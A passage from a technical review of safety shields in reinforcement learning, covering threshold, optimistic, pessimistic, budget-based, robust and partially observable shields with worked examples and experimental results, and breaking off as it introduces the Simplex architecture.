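A threshold shield avoids those two errors but has another problem. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate it with an MDP in which the agent makes one decision in each of four successive states, S0 to S3. Action A always leads safely to the next state, while action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1 and otherwise to the next state. The specification allows a risk of at most 0.1 over the four steps.

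In S0, the shield allows B. Its immediate risk is 0.1, and the agent can take A from then on, so the lowest achievable risk is 0.1. If the agent survives, the same reasoning applies in S1, S2 and S3, because the shield's calculation includes only future risk. A policy that takes B every time survives all four steps with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.6561, so it reaches a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. This is more than three times the risk threshold, even though the shield checked every action and a safe continuation existed each time.

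The shield ensures that a low-risk continuation is available at every step, but not that the policy follows it. This distinction does not matter under a classical shield, because the actions it allows add no risk.

Könighofer and colleagues consider two alternatives. The first is to forbid B altogether, which works in this MDP but in general leads to situations where the shield blocks every action even though safe policies exist. The second is to allow B only if the agent has not taken it before, as a permissive policy would. A permissive policy gives the agent a set of actions to choose from at each point, chosen so that the total risk stays within the threshold whichever actions the agent picks.

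Könighofer and colleagues describe permissive policies as conservative and hard to compute, and object that such policies restrict an agent because of risks it has already survived. After a successful B in S0, the drone or robot is in perfect condition, and blocking another B does not reduce the risk it already took. But a specification for the whole mission also counts the runs that failed in S0, so it has to limit what the surviving runs do next. Könighofer and colleagues choose the threshold shield and acknowledge that a shielded policy may fail to meet the specification.

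They also tried thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, with a horizon of 20 steps, on the windblown delivery drone, which made a long detour when its shield allowed no risk. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest route, a narrow passage between buildings with a relatively high risk of collision. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, the shield ruled out the most dangerous routes but not the short one, so the drone still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training. The agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 also learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the one that could take no risk.

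At each decision, the shield assesses risk over the next 20 steps, so a threshold of 0.05 does not limit the risk of a whole flight to 5%. This experiment hardly tests how far risk can accumulate, because a crash reduced the agents' reward and gave them a reason to avoid risks that the shield would have allowed. A policy penalized less for crashing could have taken the permitted risk repeatedly.

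### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues prove that even a shield that keeps track of past risks cannot, in general, leave every safe policy unchanged. They define a shield broadly, as any rule that takes the history so far and the policy's current choice and returns the choice to execute. A choice may be a single action or a set of probabilities for several actions. The history includes earlier choices as well as the states and actions that followed. A shield can therefore use everything that has happened so far, but it has no information about what the policy would do in situations that have not arisen.

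The two properties that Alshiekh and colleagues proved for classical shields carry over to shields that tolerate a small probability of harm. A shield is safe if every shielded policy's probability of reaching a bad state is at most the risk threshold. It is fully permissive if it never changes the choices of a policy that is already safe.

The counterexample has five states, called start, left, right, good and bad. The only action in start leads to left or right with probability 0.5 each. In both left and right, the policy can choose a safe action, which leads to good, or a risky action, which always leads to bad. The risk threshold is 0.5.

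| Choice in left | Choice in right | Probability of reaching bad | Within the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0 | yes |
| risky | safe | 0.5 | yes |
| safe | risky | 0.5 | yes |
| risky | risky | 1 | no |

Suppose we apply a shield that is both safe and fully permissive to the policy in the last row. The shield either changes the risky choice in left or leaves it alone.

If the shield changes the choice in left, it must also do so for the policy that is risky in left and safe in right, because that policy reaches left with the same history and makes the same proposal. That policy's total risk is only 0.5, so the shield is not fully permissive.

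If the shield leaves the risky choice in left alone, it must change the one in right, because otherwise the shielded policy reaches bad with probability 1. The policy that is safe in left and risky in right has the same history and proposal in right as the original policy, so the shield changes its proposal there too. This policy is also safe, so the shield is again not fully permissive. Both cases contradict the assumption.

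Heck and colleagues extend the result to every risk threshold λ strictly between 0 and 1 by adjusting the probabilities. One way is to set x to half the smaller of λ and 1 − λ. The start state then leads to left and right with probability x each, directly to bad with probability λ − x, and otherwise to good. One risky choice brings the total risk to λ, and two bring it to λ + x. For a threshold of 0.1, x is 0.05 and the totals are 0.1 and 0.15.

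The argument fails when the threshold is 0. A policy with even one risky choice is then already unsafe, so a shield can block that choice without affecting any safe policy. This is why classical shields can have both properties. A threshold above 0 applies to all branches of the future together, but a run follows only one, so the shield cannot observe what the policy would have done on the others. More memory or computing power would not supply that information.

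### Assuming the best or the worst about other branches

A shield can fill this gap with an assumption. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which calculates as if the policy took the safest possible actions on every branch except the current one. Let V(s) be the least achievable risk in state s, now without a time limit, and Q(s, d) the least risk achievable after choice d. The shield keeps a running total called the incurred risk,

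R = Σ Pr(hₖ) · (Q(sₖ, dₖ) − V(sₖ)), summed over the steps k so far,

where Pr(hₖ) is the probability of arriving at step k along the current path. Each term measures how much riskier a choice is than the safest alternative, weighted by the probability that the policy has to make that choice at all. The shield allows the choice while R is at most λ − V(s₀). Otherwise, it restricts the policy to the safest actions.

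In the four-step example, V is 0 everywhere, so R may rise to 0.1. The first B raises it to that limit. A second B would add 0.9 × 0.1 and bring R to 0.19, so the shield replaces it with A. The optimistic shield therefore prevents risk from accumulating along a single path, but not across branches. In the five-state MDP, a risky choice in either state left or state right brings R to 0.5, which is just acceptable. The shield allows both choices, and the policy reaches bad with probability 1.

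The optimistic shield is fully permissive, but its safety guarantee is weak. It guarantees only that, at every point, the choices on the current path are consistent with at least one safe policy, which may not be the actual policy. Heck and colleagues compare this to treating the policy as innocent until proven guilty.

Their pessimistic shield instead assumes that the policy takes the most dangerous actions on all other branches. It starts from the highest possible risk and adds up how much the policy's choices have reduced it, again weighted by probability. The shield restricts the policy to the safest actions until this sum, called the incurred safety, reaches the difference between the highest possible risk and the threshold.

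The highest possible risk in the four-step example is about 0.344, so the policy must first accumulate about 0.244 of incurred safety. Taking A in S0 contributes 0.073, A in S1 contributes 0.081 and A in S2 contributes 0.09, which together make 0.244. Only then does the shield allow B, on the last step. The table compares the shields for a policy that proposes B every time:

| Shield | Actions carried out | Probability of reaching a bad state |
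|---|---|---|
| Threshold shield | B, B, B, B | 0.34 |
| Optimistic shield | B, A, A, A | 0.10 |
| Pessimistic shield | A, A, A, B | 0.10 |
| Classical shield | A, A, A, A | 0 |

The pessimistic shield is safe for every policy, but it is only weakly permissive, meaning it may change a choice whenever the policy's choices so far are also consistent with some unsafe policy. In the five-state MDP, it blocks the risky action in both states and reduces the risk to 0, although the specification allows 0.5.

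A saturated shield is safe for every policy and cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. The five-state MDP has many saturated shields. One allows the risky action in left only, and another allows it in right only. A third allows it with a probability of up to 0.3 in left and 0.7 in right. Any other two probabilities that add up to 1 also work, and the total risk never exceeds 0.5. None of these shields is safer than the others, but an agent that needs the risky action in right gains nothing from a shield that allows it only in left.

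Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every risk threshold, and that it allows everything the pessimistic shield does. The proof does not provide a general algorithm for finding one, so they approximate it. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through a log of the agent's past choices. They add each choice to the shield if the worst policy it would then allow still meets the threshold. The result depends on the order in which they consider the choices, because adding a useless risk early can prevent them from adding a useful one later.

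The log can also grow while the system operates. In this online version, the shield blocks a new risky choice when the agent first proposes it, then considers allowing it from the next episode onwards. Updating the shield during an episode would be unsafe. In the five-state MDP, a run that reaches left or right would add the risky action at whichever state it reached. Each update looks safe within its own run, but the policy would get its risky action in every run.

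### Thirty-six comparisons

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on four models. One is a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit, two are grids in which a drone makes deliveries, and the fourth is a power-management system that has to serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. They tested three agents separately on each model: a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent that had learned to prefer safe choices, and a random agent that chose all actions with equal probability. With three risk thresholds per model, there were 36 combinations. In every model, some policy could avoid all risk.

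Because the least achievable risk was 0, the original δ-shield blocked every risky action for any δ, just as a classical shield would. The pessimistic shield was similarly restrictive. The additive δ-shield allowed more actions, but in 12 of the 36 combinations the remaining risk exceeded the threshold.

The table below shows some of the results. In each of the last three columns, the first number is the probability of reaching a bad state, and the second is the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. Heck and colleagues built the shield in the last column from a log of a million steps of the agent's behaviour.

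| Model and agent | Risk threshold | Risk without shield | Classical shield | Additive δ-shield | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, greedy | 0.01 | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.010; 79% |
| Small drone grid, random | 0.01 | 0.962 | 0; 72% | 0.052; 84% | 0; 72% |
| Small drone grid, greedy | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.200; 66% |
| Small drone grid, random | 0.2 | 0.962 | 0; 72% | 0.052; 84% | 0; 72% |
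| Large drone grid, greedy | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.200; 74% |

In the power-management model, the additive δ-shield had no effect, and the greedy agent's risk stayed at 0.479, almost 48 times the threshold of 0.01. But on the large drone grid, the same type of shield cut the risk from 0.912 to 0.139, within the threshold of 0.2, and allowed more of the agent's choices than the shield with a guarantee did. Designers cannot tell from the δ-shield's definition which of these will happen. They can check a particular agent and shield together afterwards, as Heck and colleagues did, but they have to repeat the check whenever the agent changes.

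The shield built from a log stayed within the threshold in every case, as the theory requires, and usually allowed the most among the safe shields. It gained nothing over the classical shield for the random agent on the small drone grid. A random agent rarely repeats the same history, so few entries in its log probably apply again. A variant that decides from the current state alone allowed 81% of this agent's choices at a threshold of 0.2, with a risk of 0.027. In the corridor, this variant was often much more restrictive than the shield that uses the history.

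The optimistic shield gave little protection. For the random agent on the large drone grid, it allowed every choice at a threshold of 0.01, and the risk was about 0.78. Heck and colleagues had to estimate the figures for the optimistic and online shields from simulated 50-step episodes, but calculated the others exactly. These estimates may be too low. With the greedy power-management agent, the optimistic shield also allowed every choice, but the simulated risk was only about 0.165 instead of 0.479.

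In most cases, the online shield was only slightly more restrictive than the one built in advance, so designers may not need to collect a log first. Computation was not an obstacle at this scale, since even the slowest shield answered about 700 queries per second and none needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory. However, the largest model had only about 87,000 states, and all the guarantees assume that designers know the model's probabilities exactly.

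### Budgets that the agent declares in advance

The impossibility proof depends on the shield not knowing what the policy would do on the other branch. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent provide the relevant part of this information. In their design, the agent always holds a risk budget, which is the highest probability of reaching a bad state that it may still incur. The initial budget equals the risk threshold. With each action, the agent also declares a budget for every state that could come next, and the shield enforces two rules:

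- The average of the declared budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the current budget.
- No declared budget may be lower than the least achievable risk of the state it applies to.

After the step, the agent continues with the budget it declared for the state it has actually reached.

In the four-step example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.1. If it chooses B in S0, it must declare a budget of 1 for the bad state, because the least achievable risk there is 1. This contributes 0.1 × 1 to the average and uses up the whole budget, so the agent must declare 0 for S1 and can take only A from then on. If it chooses A instead, it can keep the full 0.1 for later.

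Budgets also allow policies that a simple limit of one B per run would disturb. Suppose a policy chooses B with probability 25% at every step. It sometimes takes B more than once, but its total risk is 1 − 0.975⁴, or about 0.096, which is within the threshold. Its budget can fall from 0.1 to about 0.077, then 0.053, and then 0.029, which covers the 0.025 it needs in the last step.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy trained within this shield respects the risk threshold. This holds because the average budget over all possible runs never rises, so it never exceeds the original threshold. A run that has reached a bad state has a budget of 1, and no run has a negative budget, so if more than 10% of runs reached a bad state, the average budget would be above 0.1, which the first rule excludes.

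In the five-state MDP, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5 and declares one budget for left and one for right. Each state comes next with probability 0.5, so the two declared budgets may add up to at most 1. All three safe policies in the table can satisfy the rules:

| Policy | Budget for left | Budget for right |
|---|---|---|
| safe in both states | 0 | 0 |
| risky in left, safe in right | 1 | 0 |
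| safe in left, risky in right | 0 | 1 |

The policy that takes the risky action in both states would need a budget of 1 for each, for a total of 2. The shield rejects this declaration in the start state, before the agent reaches either branch. The shield can also allow randomized policies. For example, a policy that takes the risky action with probability 0.3 in left and 0.7 in right can declare those probabilities as its budgets.

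The same approach works for safe policies in general. For each possible next state, the agent can declare the actual probability that its own policy will reach a bad state from there. The weighted average of these probabilities is the policy's current risk, so the first rule holds. The second rule also holds because no policy can have less than the minimum achievable risk. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) proves under mild assumptions that a shield of this type admits every safe policy and no unsafe ones, and extends the result to estimated probabilities.

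This does not contradict the theorem of Heck and colleagues, because the two results define a shield differently. In the theorem, the policy submits only its choice of action. The policy that is risky only in left and the one that is risky in both states therefore submit the same choice in left, and the shield has to treat them alike. With budgets, the first policy can declare 1 and 0 in the start state, but no declaration would allow both of the second policy's risky actions.

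Budgets also change the meaning of non-interference. The theorem requires the shield to leave every safe policy unchanged. With budgets, every safe policy can pass unchanged if the agent makes suitable declarations. An agent that declares a budget of 0 for left and 1 for right cannot take the risky action in left, even if it would have acted safely in right. If a designer fixed the declarations in advance, the theorem would apply again. In the five-state MDP, fixed budgets that add up to 1 give the same permissions as the saturated shields.

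Budgets are hard to use with a finished policy because it does not come with declarations. Finding suitable ones requires knowing the policy's risk from every possible next state, and wrappers are meant to make this kind of analysis unnecessary. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the problem by training the policy inside the shield, so that it learns to choose actions and budgets together. The declarations do not have to be accurate, because the shield only checks that they obey the two rules. An agent that distributes its budget badly loses reward but stays within the risk threshold.

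Value iteration, the usual method for calculating the least achievable risk, starts at 0 and approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a figure that is too low and could make the shield unsafe. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use interval iteration to obtain an upper bound. If the bound is slightly too high, the shield restricts the agent more than necessary but remains safe. They prove that the best policy under the shield approaches the best safe policy as the bound becomes more accurate, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the threshold.

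They tested the method with PPO on media streaming, four grid tasks and a version of Pac-Man, with risk thresholds from 0.001 to 0.05. The shielded agents stayed within the threshold throughout training and earned close to the maximum reward on the grid tasks. In most environments, they learned slightly more slowly than PPO without a shield. The difference was much larger in two tasks where the agent had to get past a field of lava, because a shielded agent has to find a way around while an agent that ignores safety can head straight for the goal. The shielded agents also clearly outperformed PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation, two established methods that build a safety constraint into the learning algorithm. Those methods appeared to learn the constraint but did not maximise the reward.

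The Pac-Man model had more than 100,000 states, even though the designers left the coins out of the safety calculation. Budgets enlarge the problem further because the agent has to learn what to do for every combination of state and budget, which can slow learning. As with most shields, the designers must also know the probabilities that matter for safety. *ProSh* (2025) uses budgets without a model of these probabilities and instead estimates risk with a learned component, the backup critic. Its guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of those estimates, which may be poor early in training. Its theoretical results focus on deterministic environments, where each action has one possible outcome.

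## Shields built from estimated models and partial observations

The guarantees for probabilistic shields require exact transition probabilities. Designers seldom know these, so they often estimate them from past operation or a simulator. The simplest estimate is the observed frequency, so a manoeuvre that ended in a crash in 3 of 100 trials gets a crash probability of 0.03. A shield built on such estimates can allow more risk than its threshold permits, even if the rest of the calculation is correct.

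Suppose a manoeuvre causes a crash with probability 0.08, the threshold is 0.05, and the designer tries the manoeuvre 20 times. With probability 0.92²⁰, or about 19%, none of the trials ends in a crash. The estimated risk is then 0, and the shield allows the manoeuvre. This kind of error is more likely when a state offers more manoeuvres. If there are ten, all this dangerous, there is an 88% chance that at least one has no crash in its 20 trials. The calculation of the state's least achievable risk then uses the lowest estimate, which is 0, so the state is classed as safe.

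For robust shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2026) replace each estimate with a range of plausible values and build a shield that is safe even for the worst values in those ranges.

### Confidence intervals for a whole model

Their ranges are Clopper-Pearson intervals, a standard way to put bounds on an unknown probability. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in at least 95% of repeated data collections. If n trials produce no crash, the upper end u of the interval is the crash probability at which such a clean record would have only a 2.5% chance. (The other 2.5% is for errors at the lower end.) This gives (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.025, so

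u = 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

For 1,000 trials, u is about 0.0037.

A model has many transitions, however, and the shield's guarantee requires all the intervals to be right at once. With 10,000 separate 95% intervals, up to 500 could be expected to miss the true value. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore divide the permitted error among the transitions. For a joint confidence of 95% over 10,000 transitions, each interval may be wrong with probability 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005. Half of that replaces 0.025 in the formula, and the upper end rises to about 0.013. To bring it back to 0.0037, the designer would need about 3,500 trials per action instead of 1,000. The increase is modest for 10,000 transitions because the required number of trials grows only with the logarithm of the number of transitions.

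### Planning against the worst probabilities

The intervals define a robust MDP. At each step, the agent picks an action and an imaginary adversary picks the transition probabilities, which must lie within the intervals and add up to 1. The worst-case risk β(s) is 1 in a bad state. In every other state,

β(s) = min over actions a of max over μ in P(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) · β(s′),

where P(s, a) contains all the probability distributions the intervals allow and the sum runs over the next states s′. Robust value iteration applies this formula repeatedly to approximate the worst-case risk. As before, the shield needs an upper bound, and any β works if applying the right-hand side of the formula doesn't increase it in any state.

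In the small grid with the building in column 5, the data might show only that the probability of wind is between 0.03 and 0.08. At 4B, the best command is "north", which leads to a crash if the wind blows, so the adversary picks 0.08. At 3A, "north" leads to 4B if the wind blows, so the worst-case risk is 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064. At 2A, "east" leads to the dangerous cell 3A if the wind does *not* blow, so the adversary picks 0.03 and the worst-case risk is 0.97 × 0.0064, or about 0.0062. With a known wind probability of 0.05, the risk at 2A was 0.0024.

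The adversary produced the figure of 0.0062 by using a strong wind in two cells and a weak one in the third, so no single wind probability gives that figure. The method estimates each state and action separately and doesn't use the fact that the same wind blows everywhere, which makes the shield stricter than the data require.

As in Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' earlier shield, the agent declares its risk budgets in advance, but the budgets must now be sufficient under the adversary's worst choice. Their proof that the shield admits no unsafe policy then holds whatever the adversary does. The guarantee covers the real environment if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, so it holds there with the chosen confidence. They also prove that, under some conditions, the best reward under the shield approaches the best safe reward as the intervals shrink. That result is of little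 use for assessing a particular data set, because one of its bounds contains a term that can grow exponentially with the number of states.

The threshold and the confidence level address different risks. A threshold of 0.01 means that at most 1% of missions end badly if the intervals are right. At 95% confidence, there is a 5% chance that the data were misleading, in which case every machine with this shield could exceed the threshold on every mission. Before anyone collects the data, the overall probability of a bad outcome is therefore only guaranteed to be below about 6%. A designer who wants a threshold of 0.01 to mean much should choose a higher confidence level. Choosing 99.99% over the same 10,000 transitions only raises the upper end of the interval after 1,000 clean trials from 0.013 to 0.019.

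### Transitions that nobody has observed

Trials alone cannot prove that a transition is impossible. More trials without the transition lower the upper end of the interval for its probability, but never to 0. This does not matter much if designers know the graph of the MDP, meaning which transitions can occur at all, because they can then rule out a crash for a drone in open air.

If the shield's designers don't know which transitions between states are possible, any action might lead to any state, including a bad one. If the upper bound on the probability of a crash is 0.013 per move, a drone's worst-case crash risk is about 23% over 20 moves. If the drone keeps flying with no time limit, its worst-case risk is 1, so no useful shield exists.

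Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve this by assuming that every transition that exists has at least some minimum probability. Suppose the minimum is 0.01 and an action has led to the same next state in every trial. After about 1,284 trials, at the joint confidence used above, the lower end of the interval for that state's probability exceeds 0.99. This rules out a second outcome, which would need a probability of at least 0.01. With a minimum of 0.001, ruling out a second outcome takes about 12,900 trials.

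The designer has to justify the minimum probability from other knowledge, because the trials cannot confirm it. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 steps and the assumed minimum is 0.001, the learned model will probably leave out the failure, and the stated confidence will not account for that omission.

### Safety abstractions and six tests

Estimation is easier if the model leaves out whatever does not affect safety. In Pac-Man, for example, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues leave out the coins, which can be in up to 2²⁸ (about 268 million) configurations in a game with 28 free cells. Their shield uses only the positions and directions of Pac-Man and the ghost, a safety abstraction with 4,624 states.

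Their safety theorem holds for such abstractions. The theorem that the shield allows near-optimal reward also requires the abstract history to determine the full history. The Pac-Man game meets this condition because Pac-Man's past positions determine which coins remain. One of their streaming tasks apparently does not, because its abstraction leaves out a data buffer whose level changes at random.

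They tested the method on two variants of each of three environments:

| Task | Safety requirement | Highest accepted probability of violation | States in the shield's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | use the fast rate at most 50 times in 100 steps | 0.5 | 1,040 |
| Media streaming, variant | keep a randomly changing danger level at 20 or below | 0.5 | 2,222 |
| Grid with bombs | never enter a bomb cell | 0.5 | 225 |
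| Grid with bombs, variant | after a bomb, reach a medic within 10 steps and stay for one more | 0.01 | 4,950 |
| Pac-Man | never meet the ghost | 0.05 | 4,624 |
| Slippery Pac-Man | never meet the ghost | 0.5 | 4,624 |

For each action in each state, the researchers drew between 10 and 20,000 samples from a simulator and set the joint confidence to 95%. They then trained agents with PPO under four shields: one using the true probabilities, one using best estimates, a robust shield with a known graph, and a robust shield with an assumed minimum probability.

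The shield based on best estimates often earned a high reward, but it frequently missed the safety requirement when the number of samples was small or moderate. Both robust shields met the requirement wherever they could be built. They were overly cautious with little data, but with more samples their reward rose towards that of the shield that used the true probabilities.

In some cases, such as slippery Pac-Man with few samples, no robust shield existed because the intervals were so wide that even the safest policy exceeded the threshold in the worst case. The version with an unknown graph also needed a minimum number of samples before it could exclude unseen transitions.

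These experiments include too few episodes to confirm the stricter guarantees. Each safety figure is an average over three random seeds, with 15 evaluation episodes per seed. Even if all 45 episodes are free of violations, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the violation rate extends to 0.079, above the thresholds of 0.05 and 0.01. For the two tasks with those thresholds, the evidence that the shield is safe enough comes from the theorem. The experiments are more informative about the reward lost to shielding and the failures of the shield without intervals.

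### Shields that cannot observe the full state

A shield also needs the system's current state, which sensor readings may not uniquely determine. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) models the problem as a partially observable MDP, in which several states can produce the same observation. The shield tracks the belief support, the set of all states consistent with the observations and actions so far.

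Suppose the drone in the windy grid starts at 1A, can sense its column but not its row, and flies east. It is now in 2A or 2B, depending on the wind. Both commands are safe at 2B, but only "north" is safe at 2A, so the shield has to block "east". If another sensor then reports row B, the belief support shrinks to 2B and the shield can allow "east" again.

The safe set is now a collection of belief supports instead of single states. A support can be unsafe even if each of its states would be safe on its own. If only "north" is safe in one possible cell and only "east" in another, no command is safe for a drone that might be in either. There are up to 2ⁿ − 1 supports for n states, so computing the safe set can take exponential time. Carr and colleagues used a method based on satisfiability solving to compute each shield within a few minutes, including one for a task with 4,232 states.

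This shield, like a classical one, rules out all bad states and ignores how likely each transition is. The proof requires the model to include every transition that can occur. If the shield must also keep a goal reachable, the model must contain exactly those transitions, because one that cannot occur might make a dead end look like a route to the goal. Even then, the system is guaranteed to reach the goal eventually only if the policy keeps trying every allowed action. The model must also list correctly which observations each state can produce. If a faulty reading removes the true state from the belief support (the set of states considered possible), the theorem no longer applies.

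Carr and colleagues trained agents on six grid tasks with REINFORCE, a basic method that adjusts the policy after each episode. In two of the set-ups, they removed the shield after an initial phase of training, either suddenly or by applying it with a gradually falling probability. The table gives the number of violations for runs of 5,000 episodes, averaged over the tasks:

| Set-up | Violations during training | Violations after training |
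|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zero violation counts follow from the theorem because the model matched the simulation. The low counts under gradual shield removal are only empirical, but they suggest that gradual removal is a practical remedy for agents that come to depend on a shield. Giving agents the belief support without a shield helped them learn but did not prevent violations.

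The shield helped more in some tasks than in others. In one task, the agent had to reach an exit while evading a faster robot, and the shield rarely restricted the agent's choices. A random policy reached the exit in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it, so learning remained slow.

### Estimating the model during training

The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues needs samples of every action in every state before training starts, including the dangerous ones. A simulator can supply them, but collecting them on real hardware would cause the accidents the shield is meant to prevent. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the transition probabilities while the agent learns, and recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes. They assume the graph of possible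 transitions is known.

At first there are no data, so a robust shield classifies every action as too dangerous and falls back on allowing those nearly as safe as the safest available one. It cannot distinguish an action known to be risky from an untried one. If it blocked both, the agent would never collect the data needed to unblock the harmless ones. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent choose at random from all actions, including blocked ones, on 5% of steps, so their method does not guarantee safety during training.

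It also does not fully guarantee that the final policy is safe. Only one of the three estimation methods compared gives intervals with a stated confidence after a finite amount of data, and it is not the default. The shield judges each action by future risk alone, so permitted risks can add up.

They ran each configuration 100 times and calculated the final policies' risk with a model checker, which is much more precise than counting violations in a few episodes. In a task where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, policies trained without a shield crashed in 99.2% of episodes. The adaptive shield reduced this to about 4%, close to the 4.5% under a shield with the true probabilities. But the average reward under the adaptive shield was only 8.27, compared with 19.86 under the shield with the true probabilities.

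The robust calculation did not always produce safer policies. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the default robust shield led to policies that were unsafe in about 8% of episodes. The agent first found an imperfect route and collected many samples there, which narrowed the intervals. Less explored routes kept wide intervals and looked worse, so the shield kept the agent on the first route even though a safer one might have existed. An optimistic shield, which assumes the best probabilities within each interval, can do better in this task because it lets the agent try other routes.

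Looking too few steps ahead can also make a shield useless. In another task, the agent chooses between two roads and then follows its choice for 100 steps. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the agent took the riskier road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same as without a shield. When it looked 100 steps ahead, no episodes were unsafe.

### Proving safety before the numbers are known

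An adaptive shield can be proved safe if the proof covers every value the model might later take. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. An expert writes a safety model with unknown quantities and proves it safe for any valid bounds on them. During operation, measurements tighten the bounds, which lets the shield allow more actions without a new proof.

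One of their examples is a train that must stop before a given point. When the controller commands an acceleration u, the train actually accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. If the strongest braking command is B, the shield can rely on a deceleration of at least

θ_low · B − φ_high,

where θ_low is a lower bound on θ and φ_high an upper bound on φ.

For a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s with a braking command of 8 m/s², initial bounds of 0.7 and 0.6 guarantee a deceleration of 0.7 × 8 − 0.6 = 5 m/s² and a stopping distance of 40 m. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.9 and 0.2, the guaranteed deceleration rises to 7 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to about 29 m. The safety condition must be monotone, meaning that tighter bounds can never turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

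The measurements are noisy, so every new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The system starts with a total allowance for such errors, and each update uses up part of it. For example, an allowance of 10⁻⁶ covers 1,000 updates if each has a 10⁻⁹ chance of being wrong. When too little remains for an update, the system skips it, so the shield stays safe but stops becoming more permissive.

Averaging measurements makes updates more useful by reducing the margin needed for measurement error. If the error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², a bound with an error probability of 10⁻⁹ needs a margin of 3 m/s² for one measurement but only 0.3 m/s² for the average of 100. A learned policy can set the measurement weights and how much of the allowance to use, because these choices affect only performance.

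Two restrictions keep the statistics valid. The learned policy must choose the weights before it has access to the measured values, since it could otherwise keep only the most favourable ones. The system also can't reuse a measurement in a later control cycle. The first use may have influenced where the train went next, so a choice based on the train's new position could indirectly select favourable measurements.

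Feng and colleagues also handle quantities that vary from place to place, such as the slope of the track. The expert supplies a limit on how quickly the slope's effect can change with distance, and the bound from each measurement loosens as the train moves away from the measurement point.

The proof covers the whole system, including the updates, and bounds the total probability of failure. It still depends on assumptions the expert must supply, here that θ and φ are constant and that the noise is Gaussian with a known spread. Some proofs also need manual work.

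### When the shield itself is learned

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) presents ADVICE, a post-shield that needs no prior knowledge of the environment. ADVICE uses a contrastive autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each state-action pair into a short code. Training pushes the codes of safe and unsafe pairs apart, so the shield can classify a proposed action by its code. ADVICE works with continuous states and actions, whereas the tables and graphs of the other shields would need a finite abstraction of them.

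However, the shield is now a learned component too, trained on examples, and no guarantee comparable to the theorems above limits how often it accepts a dangerous action that resembles the safe ones in its training data. Its safety therefore has to be measured by testing, and the results apply only to the test conditions.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) uses the example of a warehouse delivery robot to illustrate the danger of relying on a learned model. The robot trains mostly in the main corridor and later finds a shortcut that appears to offer a high reward. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never encountered the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange proposes that agents continually estimate how reliable their model is in each region, so that a verifier can treat such a route as uncertified until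 there is enough data. The proposal is a research agenda, and no existing method can do this for large environments.

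## The Simplex architecture: switching to a trusted controller

A shield intervenes in single actions and otherwise leaves the policy in charge. In the Simplex architecture, a baseline controller takes over completely from the advanced controller, for anywhere from a few seconds to the rest of the mission. Engineers verify the baseline controller and the decision module that hands it control, but not the advanced controller. The design works with continuous quantities such as speed and distance, so engineers don't have to divide the world into a finite number of states.

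*Using simplicity to control complexity* (Sha, 2001) presented the general idea behind this design. Sha examined how reliability depends on a program's complexity and the resources available to develop it. He used this analysis to question the common belief that diversity, such as having several teams write the same program independently, makes software robust. His alternative was forward recovery, in which a system that has gone wrong moves from its current state to a safe one. A moving vehicle has to recover this way because it cannot return to where it was a second ago. Limited resources for testing and proof also go much further on a small component than on a large one. If engineers use them on the baseline controller and the decision module, a mistake by the advanced controller reduces performance but not safety.

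*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares the Simplex architecture to a driving instructor's car with a second steering wheel and a second set of brakes. The learner can drive badly as long as the instructor can step in. An instructor who never let the learner drive would also keep the car safe, but the learner would get no practice. The difficult part of a Simplex design is therefore the switching rule, which should leave the advanced controller in charge for as long as safely possible.

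### The last moment to brake

For the vehicle approaching an obstacle, the baseline controller brakes fully. From 20 m/s, the vehicle needs 25 m to stop. The decision module acts only once per control period, which lasts T = 0.1 s, so when it accepts a command, it must ensure that the vehicle can still stop before the obstacle if braking starts at the end of the period.

If the vehicle accelerates at a during the period, it covers vT + aT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + aT. With a braking deceleration of b, it then needs another (v + aT)²/(2b) to stop. The decision module can therefore accept the command if the gap d satisfies

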